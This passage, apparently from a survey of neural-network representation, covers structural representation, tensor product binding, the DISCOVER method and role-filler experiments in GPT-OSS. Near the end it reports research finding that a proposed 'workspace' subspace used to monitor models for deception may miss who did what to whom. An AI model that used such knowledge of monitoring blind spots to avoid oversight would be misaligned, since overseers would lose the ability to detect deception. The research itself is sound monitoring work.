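Artiga argues that the requirement of use can be too easy to meet. Some crickets have hearing organs that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose a single cell switches on when there is ultrasound, and fires 50 times faster than when it is off. The ultrasound's frequency might be 20,000 times that of the background noise, so the relation between the cell's states corresponds to a relation between the sounds. The correspondence also helps explain how the cricket escapes. So a simple on-off detector would count as a structural representation, although many supporters of the theory wanted to separate map-like representations from detectors.

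A stricter version requires the system to use the relations between its states as well as the states themselves. A driver going from Paris to Berlin uses the distances between dots on a map, but the cricket doesn't use the relation between on and off. A colour classifier may also fail this test, because it processes one input at a time and never compares its activation for blue with its activation for purple. The distance between those activations may still have an effect, since later layers often respond similarly to nearby activations, but it is debatable whether that counts as using the distance.

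The networks that do modular addition are a better case of content given by relations among states. They combine angles, so the order of the numbers around the circle determines the answer. The intervention on weekdays shows that a language model uses an activation's position on the circle, but showing that the model gets from one day to another by moving around the circle requires further evidence.

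Williams discusses evidence of this kind from Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its activation. Adding the same vector when the model was about to output "China" or "Somalia" could make it output "Beijing" or "Mogadishu" instead. This suggests that the model's processing is sensitive to the offset between a country and its capital. But the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only moved the right city up the model's ranking. Williams also warns that sensitivity to offsets wouldn't show that a model is sensitive to distance in general, which RSA measures.

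Success relevance is harder to test in a language model. The statistics of how people use colour words resemble the relations between colours, so the activations that Abdou and colleagues measured could correspond to colours only because they correspond to those statistics. To separate the two, a researcher has to decide whether success means being right about colours or predicting what people write about them. Training on next-word prediction rewards predicting what people write, as it does with grammatical errors. Williams suggests that later training on human ratings may favour being right about colours, since raters judge what an answer means. The requirement of use rules out Newman's arbitrary lists of pairs, but researchers can't use it to determine whether the activations represent colours or colour words until they specify the task.

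### When the geometry misleads

Even relations that are easy to see can be a poor guide to what a network computes. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that classified strings of 0s and 1s by two features. One feature was easy, because it depended on a linear function of the input, and the other was hard and highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

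The hard feature is like the tiger in Fodor and Lepore's landscape, because it changes the overall picture very little but completely determines one of the outputs. A plot of the directions with the most variance showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible pattern for the hard one. Single neurons were also misleading, because even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

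RSA was equally misleading. It made networks trained on both tasks look very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard tasks looked more similar to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than to one another.

Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, and these tend to keep a larger share of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other part is that there can be several ways to compute a nonlinear feature. A simple example is a network that has to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could use one neuron for "at least one" and another for "both", and subtract the second from the first. Or it could use one neuron for "only the first" and another for "only the second", and add them:

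| Inputs | "At least one" and "both" | "Only the first" and "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The two networks always give the same answer, but the correlation between their tables of distances is −0.79. Each network also produces the same activations for a pair of inputs that have different activations in the other, so no formula could convert either set of activations into the other.

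Homomorphic encryption, a more extreme case, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the correct one. The calculation is perfectly systematic, but someone without the key could learn very little from how the encrypted states are arranged. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

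Interventions don't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same methods that favour high-variance features. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of others, so that one of several mechanisms looks like the only one. In the experiment with two classifications, a researcher could notice a missed feature, because changing the easy feature would leave one of the two outputs unexplained. Researchers have no complete list of a language model's behaviours to check, so they could overlook a missed feature there.

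## Fillers and roles: encoding which element is where

A plain sum of concept vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", as are the distances from a structural probe. If *cats* is (1, 0) and *dogs* is (0, 1), the nouns add up to (1, 1) either way. McCoy and colleagues point out that order matters in many other domains too, since 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "If P, then Q" differs from "If Q, then P". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network, or a brain, keeps track of which pieces of information go together.

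Adding a vector for each grammatical position still doesn't encode which noun is the subject. Let *subject* be (1, 1) and *object* be (1, −1). The two nouns and the two positions add up to (3, 1) whichever noun is the subject, because addition doesn't pair each noun with its position.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) treats a structure as a set of pairs, each made of a filler, which is an element of the structure, and a role, which is the position it occupies. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers are 3 and 7, and their roles are numerator and denominator. Smolensky combines each filler with its role by multiplication.

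The tensor product of a filler vector $f$ and a role vector $r$, written $f \otimes r$, is a table of every number in $f$ multiplied by every number in $r$. A tensor product representation adds up the tables for all the pairs:

$$M = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

With the vectors above, and leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

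where the first table is *cats* times *subject* and the second is *dogs* times *object*. For "dogs chase cats", the nouns swap roles:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different encodings, and a simple calculation called unbinding recovers the filler of any role. For the subject, it multiplies the matrix by the unbinding vector (1/2, 1/2):

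$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1/2 \\ 1/2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1/2 \\ 1/2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The results are *cats* and *dogs*, the correct subjects. This works because multiplying (1/2, 1/2) by *subject*, number by number, and adding the products gives 1, while doing the same with *object* gives 0, so the subject comes through unchanged and the object disappears. The vector (1/2, −1/2) gives 0 with *subject* and 1 with *object*, so it recovers the object.

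### When unbinding is exact

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence requires each role vector to have at least as many numbers as there are roles. The example leaves out the verb because its role vectors have only two numbers each, so a third role vector would have to be a weighted sum of the other two. If *verb* were (1, 0), which is half of *subject* plus half of *object*, unbinding the subject of "cats chase dogs" would give *cats* plus half of *chase*.

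The role vectors don't have to be at right angles. Suppose *subject* is (1, 0) and *object* is (1, 1). Unbinding with the subject vector returns *cats* plus *dogs*, an error Smolensky calls intrusion, but unbinding with (1, −1) recovers *cats* exactly. When a structure has too many roles for exact unbinding, the errors build up gradually, and McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can remain highly accurate in practice.

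### Allowing for a change of coordinates

A trained network's activation is a list of numbers, not a table, and there is no reason to expect those numbers to line up with products of fillers and roles. McCoy and colleagues therefore test a more flexible version:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix that turns the table into a vector of the same length as the activation, and $b$ is a constant vector. Without $W$, the sizes would often be incompatible. For example, because 127 is prime, a table could match an activation of 127 numbers only if each filler or each role were a single number.

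The other reason is that two encodings can have the same structure in different coordinates, just as the same heights can be given in metres or feet. One network's numbers might be a shuffled, rotated or stretched version of another's. Later layers can easily undo such changes, so McCoy and colleagues don't count them as a difference in structure. The constant $b$ accounts for whatever is the same for every input, so Zhang and McCoy could ignore "the" and "will", which appeared in the same places in all their sentences.

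### A family of encodings

This flexibility lets the hypothesis also cover some more compact ways to bind vectors. Tensor products take up a lot of room, since a filler and a role of 20 numbers each need a table of 400. Researchers have therefore devised smaller alternatives, known as vector symbolic architectures. Holographic reduced representations, for instance, use circular convolution, which sums the table's entries along wrapped-around diagonals. Another method multiplies the two vectors number by number, which keeps only the table's main diagonal.

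Since $W$ can select and add up entries, it can turn a tensor product into any of these. McCoy and colleagues report that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of their formula. In the example, let $p$ and $q$ be the top row of the table and $s$ and $t$ the bottom row:

| Encoding | Calculation from the table | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | $p,\ q,\ s,\ t$ | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
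| Circular convolution | $p+t,\ q+s$ | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Number-by-number product | $p,\ t$ | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Separate slots | $\frac{p+q}{2},\ \frac{s+t}{2},\ \frac{p-q}{2},\ \frac{s-t}{2}$ | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Plain sum | $p,\ s$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

A close fit between the formula and a network's activations therefore doesn't show which of these encodings the network uses. When *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) compared binding methods, number-by-number products did about as well as tensor products once the vectors were long enough. McCoy and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because they are interested in what the family shares, which is that multiplication binds each filler to its role and addition combines the pairs.

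Even this description may be too specific. The fourth row contains the subject's vector followed by the object's, which a network could produce by keeping each noun in its own block of numbers, without multiplying anything. Smolensky noted that many early networks worked this way. For example, NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of units for each of seven letter positions. So a good fit is evidence about the form of an activation, not about the operations that produced it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they study usually have no built-in tensor product, and they leave open how the networks arrive at this form.

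The last row shows that $W$ can also discard the word order. If the fillers and their roles can't be recovered from the result, a fit to the formula is not evidence that a network encodes order.

### Why analogies and probes work

If activations have this form, some familiar findings follow from it. One is that vectors can complete analogies, as when *king* minus *man* plus *woman* comes out close to *queen*. Zhang and McCoy derive the equivalent for sequences of numbers. Write ⟨3 1 0⟩ for the activation that encodes the sequence 3, 1, 0. If a 5 replaces the 1, the activation changes by

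$$\langle 3\ 5\ 0\rangle - \langle 3\ 1\ 0\rangle = W\big((f_5 - f_1)\otimes r_{\text{2nd}}\big)$$

The pairs for 3 and 0 appear in both activations, so they cancel, and so does $b$. The same replacement in 2, 1, 7 leaves exactly the same difference, because there the pairs for 2 and 7 cancel. It follows that

$$\langle 2\ 1\ 7\rangle - \langle 3\ 1\ 0\rangle + \langle 3\ 5\ 0\rangle = \langle 2\ 5\ 7\rangle$$

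The effect of replacing a 1 with a 5 depends on the role. Making that replacement in third position would add a different vector than making it in another position, whereas a plain sum predicts the same change in every position.

The other finding is that linear probes can often read off which element is in a given position. Zhang and McCoy show that such a probe can be an unbinding operation in disguise. To find the subject from an activation $h$, one would subtract $b$, reverse $W$ to get back the table $M$, unbind the subject, and compare the result with each word's vector. The score for *cats* is

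$$\text{score} = f_{\text{cats}}^\top\, M\, u_{\text{subject}}$$

where $u_{\text{subject}}$ is the unbinding vector. Every step is linear, so they all collapse into one weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes. In the example, the score is $(p+q)/2$, which is 1 for "cats chase dogs" and 0 for "dogs chase cats". The score for *cats* as the object is $(p-q)/2$. The two probes look like separate detectors, but they use the same vector for *cats* and differ only in the unbinding vector.

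The derivation also shows why a probe's weights can differ from the vector the probe detects. When *subject* was (1, 0) and *object* was (1, 1), the vector that recovered the subject was (1, −1), because it also had to cancel the object.

Reversing $W$ is the weak step. In one of Zhang and McCoy's networks, the activation has 256 numbers and the table has 4,096, so $W$ has no exact inverse. They use an approximate inverse with a penalty that limits the influence of directions that $W$ nearly erases. The resulting probes were usually nearly as accurate as trained ones. Zhang and McCoy say they have no principled explanation for this, though they suspect the tables for real inputs occupy only a small part of the available space.

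### Pairs built from parts or stored whole

Neither derivation shows that a network builds its pairs from fillers and roles. If a network had learned unrelated vectors for *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object*, as if they were different words, the shared pairs in an analogy would still cancel. Cancelling requires only that each pair add a fixed vector to a sum. Probes could also work, as long as the pairs' vectors were independent of one another.

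In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized this way of storing pairs whole. They considered a network that represents "John loves Mary" with the features *John-subject*, *loves* and *Mary-object*. In such a network, *Mary-object* is no more related to *Mary-subject* than to any other feature, because the two are alike only in the labels that researchers give them.

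They also raised a problem about longer sentences. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A network could avoid this with more specific features, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, but it would need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this a "grotesque explosion of primitives".

A tensor product representation with only *subject* and *object* as roles would confuse the same two sentences. But Smolensky allows a role to be a product itself. The role of the person who is loved can be *loves* times *object*, so Mary's contribution is

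$$f_{\text{Mary}} \otimes f_{\text{loves}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}$$

This needs no new basic vectors, but with 20 numbers in each vector, the table grows from 400 entries to 8,000.

The number of vectors required gives some reason to doubt that language models store a separate vector for each word-role pair. With 10,000 words and 10 roles, a model would need 100,000 unrelated vectors, compared with 10,010 if it combined word vectors with role vectors. The argument is much weaker for a network that handles 26 letters in six positions, since it would need to learn only 156 vectors.

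A good fit to the formula also doesn't show that the network builds its representations from separate fillers and roles. If the filler and role vectors are one-hot, with a 1 in a different position for each filler or role and 0 everywhere else, then each filler-role pair has its own entry in the table. $W$ can then assign that pair any vector. McCoy and colleagues call such solutions degenerate because they have the form of a tensor product but store a separate vector for every pair.

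Researchers can tell the two possibilities apart by leaving certain pairs out of the data used to fit the formula, then testing it on inputs that contain them. Suppose they fit it to sentences in which *dogs* is sometimes the object but never the subject, while other nouns appear in both roles. If the network builds its pairs from parts, the vectors for *dogs* and *subject* are enough to predict the vector for the missing pair, *dogs-as-subject*. If it stores pairs whole, the other sentences provide no information about that vector.

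McCoy and colleagues calculate the best score that an approximation could get without systematic binding. Suppose a list has three letters in positions where they never appeared when the approximation was fitted. The approximation might still place the other letters correctly and identify the remaining three, but it could only order those three by chance. It would be right one time in six, or $1/n!$ of the time for $n$ withheld letter-position pairs. For most of the networks they tested, the approximation scored well above this. They withheld the pairs only when fitting the approximation, not when training the networks.

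### The dispute over symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about features was part of a larger argument about the mind. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, hoped to explain thinking without symbols and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They defended the classical explanation, which is that thoughts are made of symbols the mind can recombine, as sentences are made of words.

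*Connectionism and the language of thought* presents their argument as a dilemma. If a network only associates unstructured states, it can't explain much of cognition. If it does process structured representations, it merely implements a symbol system, and the explanation of cognition comes from the theory of the symbols. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument assumes connectionists avoid structured representations, although many had tried to build them.

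Smolensky's work on tensor products began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It shows that vectors can have structure, but it is less clear whether this is the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. In a classical system, the symbol for "John loves Mary" literally contains the symbol for "Mary". The table for "cats chase dogs" is a sum of its pairs, but none of its rows or columns is the vector for *cats*, which appears only after unbinding. One could reply that this doesn't matter as long as later processing can access the parts.

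Smolensky also rejected the idea that networks should merely implement symbol systems, because he thought the result would be as brittle as existing symbolic programs. In his intermediate view, now called limitivism, networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realize them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues favour this view but leave open whether the limit concerns training, size, precision or something else.

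They point out that role-filler approximations of language models usually work well but not perfectly. This is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers could also have chosen slightly wrong roles. Stronger evidence comes from a decoder trained to rebuild sentences from activations of the language model GPT-OSS. It got 71% right from the real activations and 96% from the role-filler approximations, although it had never been trained on them. The decoder had apparently learned to rely on a structure that the real activations follow only approximately. The deviations from that structure could be noise, or they could carry useful information that discrete symbols would miss.

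Even a clean role-filler structure wouldn't guarantee the systematic behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. This may be because networks arrange their vectors systematically only for combinations that appeared in training. Older word vectors show how this could happen. When *queen* fits the analogy with *king*, *man* and *woman*, it is because training moved its vector there, and without any examples of the word, the vector could have ended up anywhere.

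## Testing role-filler structure in trained networks

McCoy and colleagues test for role-filler structure by replacing a network's activations with vectors built to have that structure and checking whether the network still gives the right answers. They call this procedure DISCOVER, for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* introduced it for recurrent networks in 2018, and their 2026 work extends it to transformers, including large language models.

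### The procedure

For a network that reverses lists of letters, DISCOVER has four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions that the network uses to arrange the letters.
2. Fit the formula $h = W(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i) + b$ to the encoder's activations, by adjusting the letter vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the squared error is as small as possible.
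3. Feed the formula's output to the network's own decoder in place of the real activation.
4. Count how often the decoder produces the whole reversed list correctly.

The formula now replaces the encoder entirely. McCoy and colleagues fit it only to the activations and leave the decoder unchanged, so the formula and the decoder can't adapt to each other.

They compared five role schemes. For the list Q M Z C, the schemes assign these roles:

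| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles for lists of up to six letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | first, and fourth from last | second, and third from last | third, and second from last | fourth, and last | 21 |
| Wickelroles | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end | 729 |
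| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

Bag of words is the null hypothesis, because it records which letters are in the list and nothing about their order.

With bidirectional roles, the decoder got at least 99.98% of lists right in all ten copies of the reversing network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles did badly. This difference is evidence about which direction the network counts in, which couldn't be inferred from its perfect score. Counting from the right also makes sense for this task, since the decoder has to produce the last letter first.

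It may seem odd that left-to-right roles could fail, given that they contain enough information to rebuild any list. The reason is that the formula is quite restrictive. If every letter in every left-to-right position adds a fixed vector, then

$$\langle Q\ M\ Z\rangle - \langle Q\ S\rangle + \langle V\ S\rangle = \langle V\ M\ Z\rangle$$

because Q is first in both of the lists that contain it, and so cancels. In a network that counts from the right, Q is third from last in one list and second from last in the other. The two contributions differ, and the equation fails. A left-to-right formula obeys the equation whatever the activations are like, so it can't fit that network well.

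### Other architectures and tasks

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it, which means taking letters alternately from the start and the end (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). They used a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network, a standard transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer that they designed for the purpose. In a standard transformer, the decoder can use a separate vector for each letter, so no vector has to hold more than one letter. In the bottleneck version, the decoder can use only the vector at the first position, so that vector must hold the whole list.

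Bidirectional roles worked in every case, with average accuracy above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for bottleneck transformers that reverse lists. Left-to-right roles were generally more accurate than right-to-left roles for copying and less accurate for reversing. Neither did well on most of the interleaving networks, which have to work from both ends of the list.

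A scheme with more roles has more numbers to adjust, but that doesn't by itself explain the differences in score. Bidirectional roles scored better than Wickelroles every time, even though there are only 21 of them, compared with 729 Wickelroles. Left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have the same number of roles and often got very different scores.

DISCOVER might also find order in any network, so the alphabetizing networks, which don't need the original order, serve as a control. Bag of words approximated these networks at least reasonably well for all four architectures, whereas it had failed on every task that depends on order. Bidirectional roles still did somewhat better for most architectures, so these networks seem to keep some trace of the original order. For the standard transformer, even the best scheme reached only 87.1%. Either its encoding is only roughly a sum of filler-role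 pairs, or it uses roles that nobody tried.

### What a good fit leaves open

Bidirectional roles can fit a network well even if it encodes position only from the left. The fit can give the same vector to all roles that share a left-to-right position, such as "first, and fourth from last" and "first, and third from last". The success of bidirectional roles therefore doesn't show that the networks encode position from both ends, because a role scheme that fits well may include distinctions that are absent from the network.

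To find out exactly which distinctions a network makes, a researcher would have to simplify the successful scheme until any further simplification made it less accurate. McCoy and colleagues don't do this, because they want to know whether networks use any role-filler structure, rather than which one. This leaves a significant gap for anyone who wants to know what a particular network encodes.

DISCOVER also doesn't explain how a network computes its activations or how later layers use them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing the structure of a complete feather rather than studying how feathers grow.

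A network can also score perfectly after substitution when the formula fits only rather loosely. Zhang and McCoy got 99.97% correct answers after substitution for a group of small networks. For the simplest network in that group that reversed sequences, the formula explained only 83% of the variance, but the decoder still got every sequence right.

### Full stops in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues examined the vector for each sentence's final full stop at five layers in each of seven language models. They trained decoders to rebuild the sentences from these vectors. The decoders reproduced every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", word for word, and typically did the same for more than half of the complex sentences, which could contain joined, subordinate or passive clauses.

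They then fed role-filler approximations to the same decoders. For lists of nouns, approximations with bidirectional roles did about as well as the real activations. Approximations that defined each noun's role by the preceding noun did much worse, even though this scheme has 301 roles and the bidirectional one has only 12. For the simple sentences, the roles *subject*, *verb* and *object* gave a perfect score.

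In the simple sentences, the subject is always the second word, so only the complex sentences can distinguish grammatical roles from word positions. McCoy and colleagues compared bidirectional roles with syntactic roles, which identify a word by its path through the parse tree (for example, "adjective modifying the subject of the main verb"). Bidirectional roles gave much better approximations.

This was surprising, since earlier work had found a good deal of syntax in language models. The decoders had learned to write out words in order, which may have favoured an encoding of word order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to produce a parse tree from the full stop's activation, but bidirectional roles still fit best. The activation apparently stores mainly the order of the words, and a decoder can work out the parse from that. The syntax that other researchers found could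 be in the vectors for the words, where Hewitt and Manning looked for it with their structural probe.

### Better answers from the approximation

These are the complex sentences that the decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer rebuilt better from the approximations than from the real activations (96% against 71%). McCoy and colleagues think the decoder relies on a structure that the real activations follow only roughly. If they are right, the formula helps by removing the deviations from that structure.

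This seems a good explanation of the decoder's behaviour, because the decoder could hardly have learned to use a structure absent from its training data. But the deviations aren't necessarily noise. The formula receives the words and their positions directly, so its output always reflects the correct sentence. It also leaves out everything in the activation that isn't a sum of separate contributions from each word.

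Zhang and McCoy's results suggest that language models encode a lot that such a sum leaves out. They fitted the formula to the full stop's activation at the last layer, using sentences like "the actor will see the chef." The formula explained 64% of the variance in OLMo-2-13B, 71% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20B. It explained at least 90% in three embedding models, which developers train specifically to summarize a text in one vector.

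The sentences differed only in the subject, verb and object, and the fit could give each word in each role its own vector. Most of the variation it missed must therefore depend on combinations of words. Perhaps a model's predictions about what happens after a detective visits a spy differ from what the separate words would suggest. A decoder that only repeats the sentence might do better without this information, while the language model may need it to predict the next sentence.

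### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test whether a language model uses the structure itself, McCoy and colleagues turned to tasks that GPT-OSS can do without a separate decoder:

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | Apply a function that puts Q at the start of a list to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
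| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The dancer recognized the tutor. | The dancer recognizes the tutor. |
| Questions | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks. McCoy and colleagues then replaced its vectors for every token of the problem, at every layer, with role-filler approximations and left the vectors for the fixed instructions unchanged. GPT-OSS generated its answer from these vectors.

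The researchers compared schemes in which each token's vector encodes only that token with schemes in which it also encodes all earlier tokens. They also compared general positions, such as "third from the left", with task-specific positions. For code, a task-specific position might be "second letter in the list called x". For arithmetic, it includes the operators that have appeared so far, since these affect the order of the calculation.

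The best scheme on all six tasks combined task-specific positions with the earlier tokens. Each of its roles specifies both a word's position and the position of the token whose vector encodes that word. In "The tall poet helped the spy", the vector for "poet" contains *tall* in the role "subject's adjective, as encoded at the subject", while the vector for "spy" contains it in the role "subject's adjective, as encoded at the object". These separate roles allow *tall* to affect the two vectors differently, which makes sense because it describes only the poet.

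With these approximations, GPT-OSS's average accuracy stayed close to normal on every task. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

The task-specific scheme's lead on the three language tasks is fairly weak evidence, because general positions came close and the task-specific scheme had more roles on every task except syllogisms. McCoy and colleagues also assumed the same roles at all layers, although different layers probably encode different things. If a layer ignores a distinction between roles, the fit can give those roles the same vector, so the result doesn't establish that every layer encodes the full scheme.

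### Editing one filler or one role

If an activation is a sum of filler-role pairs, a researcher should be able to exchange one pair and leave the rest alone. To change the last letter of Q M Z to U, they would calculate

$$\langle Q\ M\ Z\rangle - W(f_Z \otimes r_{\text{3rd}}) + W(f_U \otimes r_{\text{3rd}}) \approx \langle Q\ M\ U\rangle$$

where ⟨Q M Z⟩ is the network's real activation and the other two terms come from the fitted formula. A reversing network should then output U M Q. Such edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks. They also worked on full stops, with an accuracy close to that of the decoder on unedited activations.

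In GPT-OSS, an edit has to change more than one vector. According to the fitted scheme, *spy* in "The spy helped the poet" is part of the vector for every later token as well as its own. To change it to *astronaut*, McCoy and colleagues edited all of these vectors at every layer. They tested 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some examples are:

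| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

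Changing an adjective's role without changing the word makes GPT-OSS respond to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite. This edit would not be possible if the representation were a plain sum of concepts.

McCoy and colleagues also edited only the vectors for the relevant words. Edits to fillers generally still worked almost as well, but edits to roles became much less accurate. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word, while spreading information about its place in the structure across many tokens.

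An edit that moves an adjective could work by changing its position in the word order, without involving grammar at all. To check this, they compared pairs of edits such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

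Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth. If only word order mattered, the vectors for either edit would work on either sentence. For this pair, when changing the tense, each edit's vectors worked every time on their own sentence and never on the other. The results were less clear for sentences with relative clauses. In the worst case, the vectors worked 98% and 100% of the time on the right sentences, but also 39% and 61% of the time on the wrong ones. Grammatical structure clearly makes a difference in GPT-OSS here, though word order may too.

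Zhang and McCoy used a similar edit to reproduce activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They gave language models prompts like "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "actor". Patching in an activation from the same prompt about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". They calculated this activation by exchanging the subject's filler, instead of copying it from another run. Across all layers and positions, the effects of calculated and copied activations had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in each of three models.

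### Pairs the fit has never seen

None of these results rules out that a network stores *dogs-as-subject* and *dogs-as-object* as unrelated units. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial encoders. One followed the role-filler formula with random vectors, and the other had a separate random vector for every letter-position pair. They trained a decoder for each, and both systems copied lists correctly more than 99% of the time. DISCOVER worked well on both encoders when the test lists contained only pairs used in the fit. When the lists contained pairs withheld from the fit, it worked only on the encoder that followed the formula.

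They then applied this test to the trained networks. For the letter networks, they fitted the formula to lists in which A never came first, B never came second, and so on up to F. They also withheld the corresponding positions counted from the right. Guessing the order of $n$ withheld letters gives a baseline of $1/n!$, which is 50% for two letter-position pairs and about 4% for four. With several withheld pairs, the approximations beat this baseline by a wide margin for every combination of network and task except the standard transformer that interleaves lists.

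McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that encourages the fit to leave some dimensions unused, to discourage the formula itself from storing pairs whole. For full stops, the penalty raised accuracy in three language models from 0% to between 86% and 90% in the tests they used to choose its strength, with five withheld pairs in each example. Guessing the order would succeed once in 120 tries. A failure on unseen pairs may therefore come from the fit rather than the network.

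In GPT-OSS, the approximations generalized well on five of the six tasks but not on arithmetic. With two withheld pairs, the penalty raised arithmetic accuracy from 8% to 43%, still below the 50% baseline. The real baseline is probably higher, because swapping the two numbers in a multiplication doesn't change the answer. Accuracy on the other five tasks was between 94% and 100% on the same kind of test.

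It is unclear why arithmetic was different. With only ten digits, there may have been too few examples to fit how fillers and roles combine. Or GPT-OSS may encode numbers differently depending on their place in the expression. In either case, the high accuracy of the approximations and edits in arithmetic is not evidence that GPT-OSS builds its encodings of arithmetic problems from separate fillers and roles.

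### Looking in part of the activation

With DISCOVER, researchers try to reconstruct the whole activation, but they can also use probes to look for role-filler structure in part of it. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a network trained on Othello, in which earlier researchers had found linear probes for the contents of each square. They trained a single probe with a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a matrix that combines them. They could recover the separate linear probes from this one probe's parameters. The directions for each square and colour therefore share a common structure, in which the squares are roles and the colours are fillers.

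Roles may also be missing from a part of the activation that matters in practice. Gurnee and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a small part of a language model's residual stream contains the concepts the model could put into words. They find this "workspace" by calculating, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction that most directly raises that token's score on average. The workspace accounts for 6–7% of the variance in the activations. One proposed use is to monitor a model for signs of deception before it produces output.

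A monitor would need to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", which contain the same concepts. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the workspace preserves this kind of difference in three language models. They used sentences that varied who did something to whom independently of word order. Linear probes on the full residual stream identified an entity's role almost perfectly. Probes on the workspace did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size.

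The researchers also removed each activation's ten most active workspace directions. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, this specifically damaged the model's ability to report who did what. In the other two models, it did no more specific damage than removing random directions. All three models encode the roles, but a monitor that reads only the workspace could miss them. Researchers who claim that a model represents who did what to whom therefore have to specify the part of the activation as well as the layer and token.

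### Learning the roles automatically

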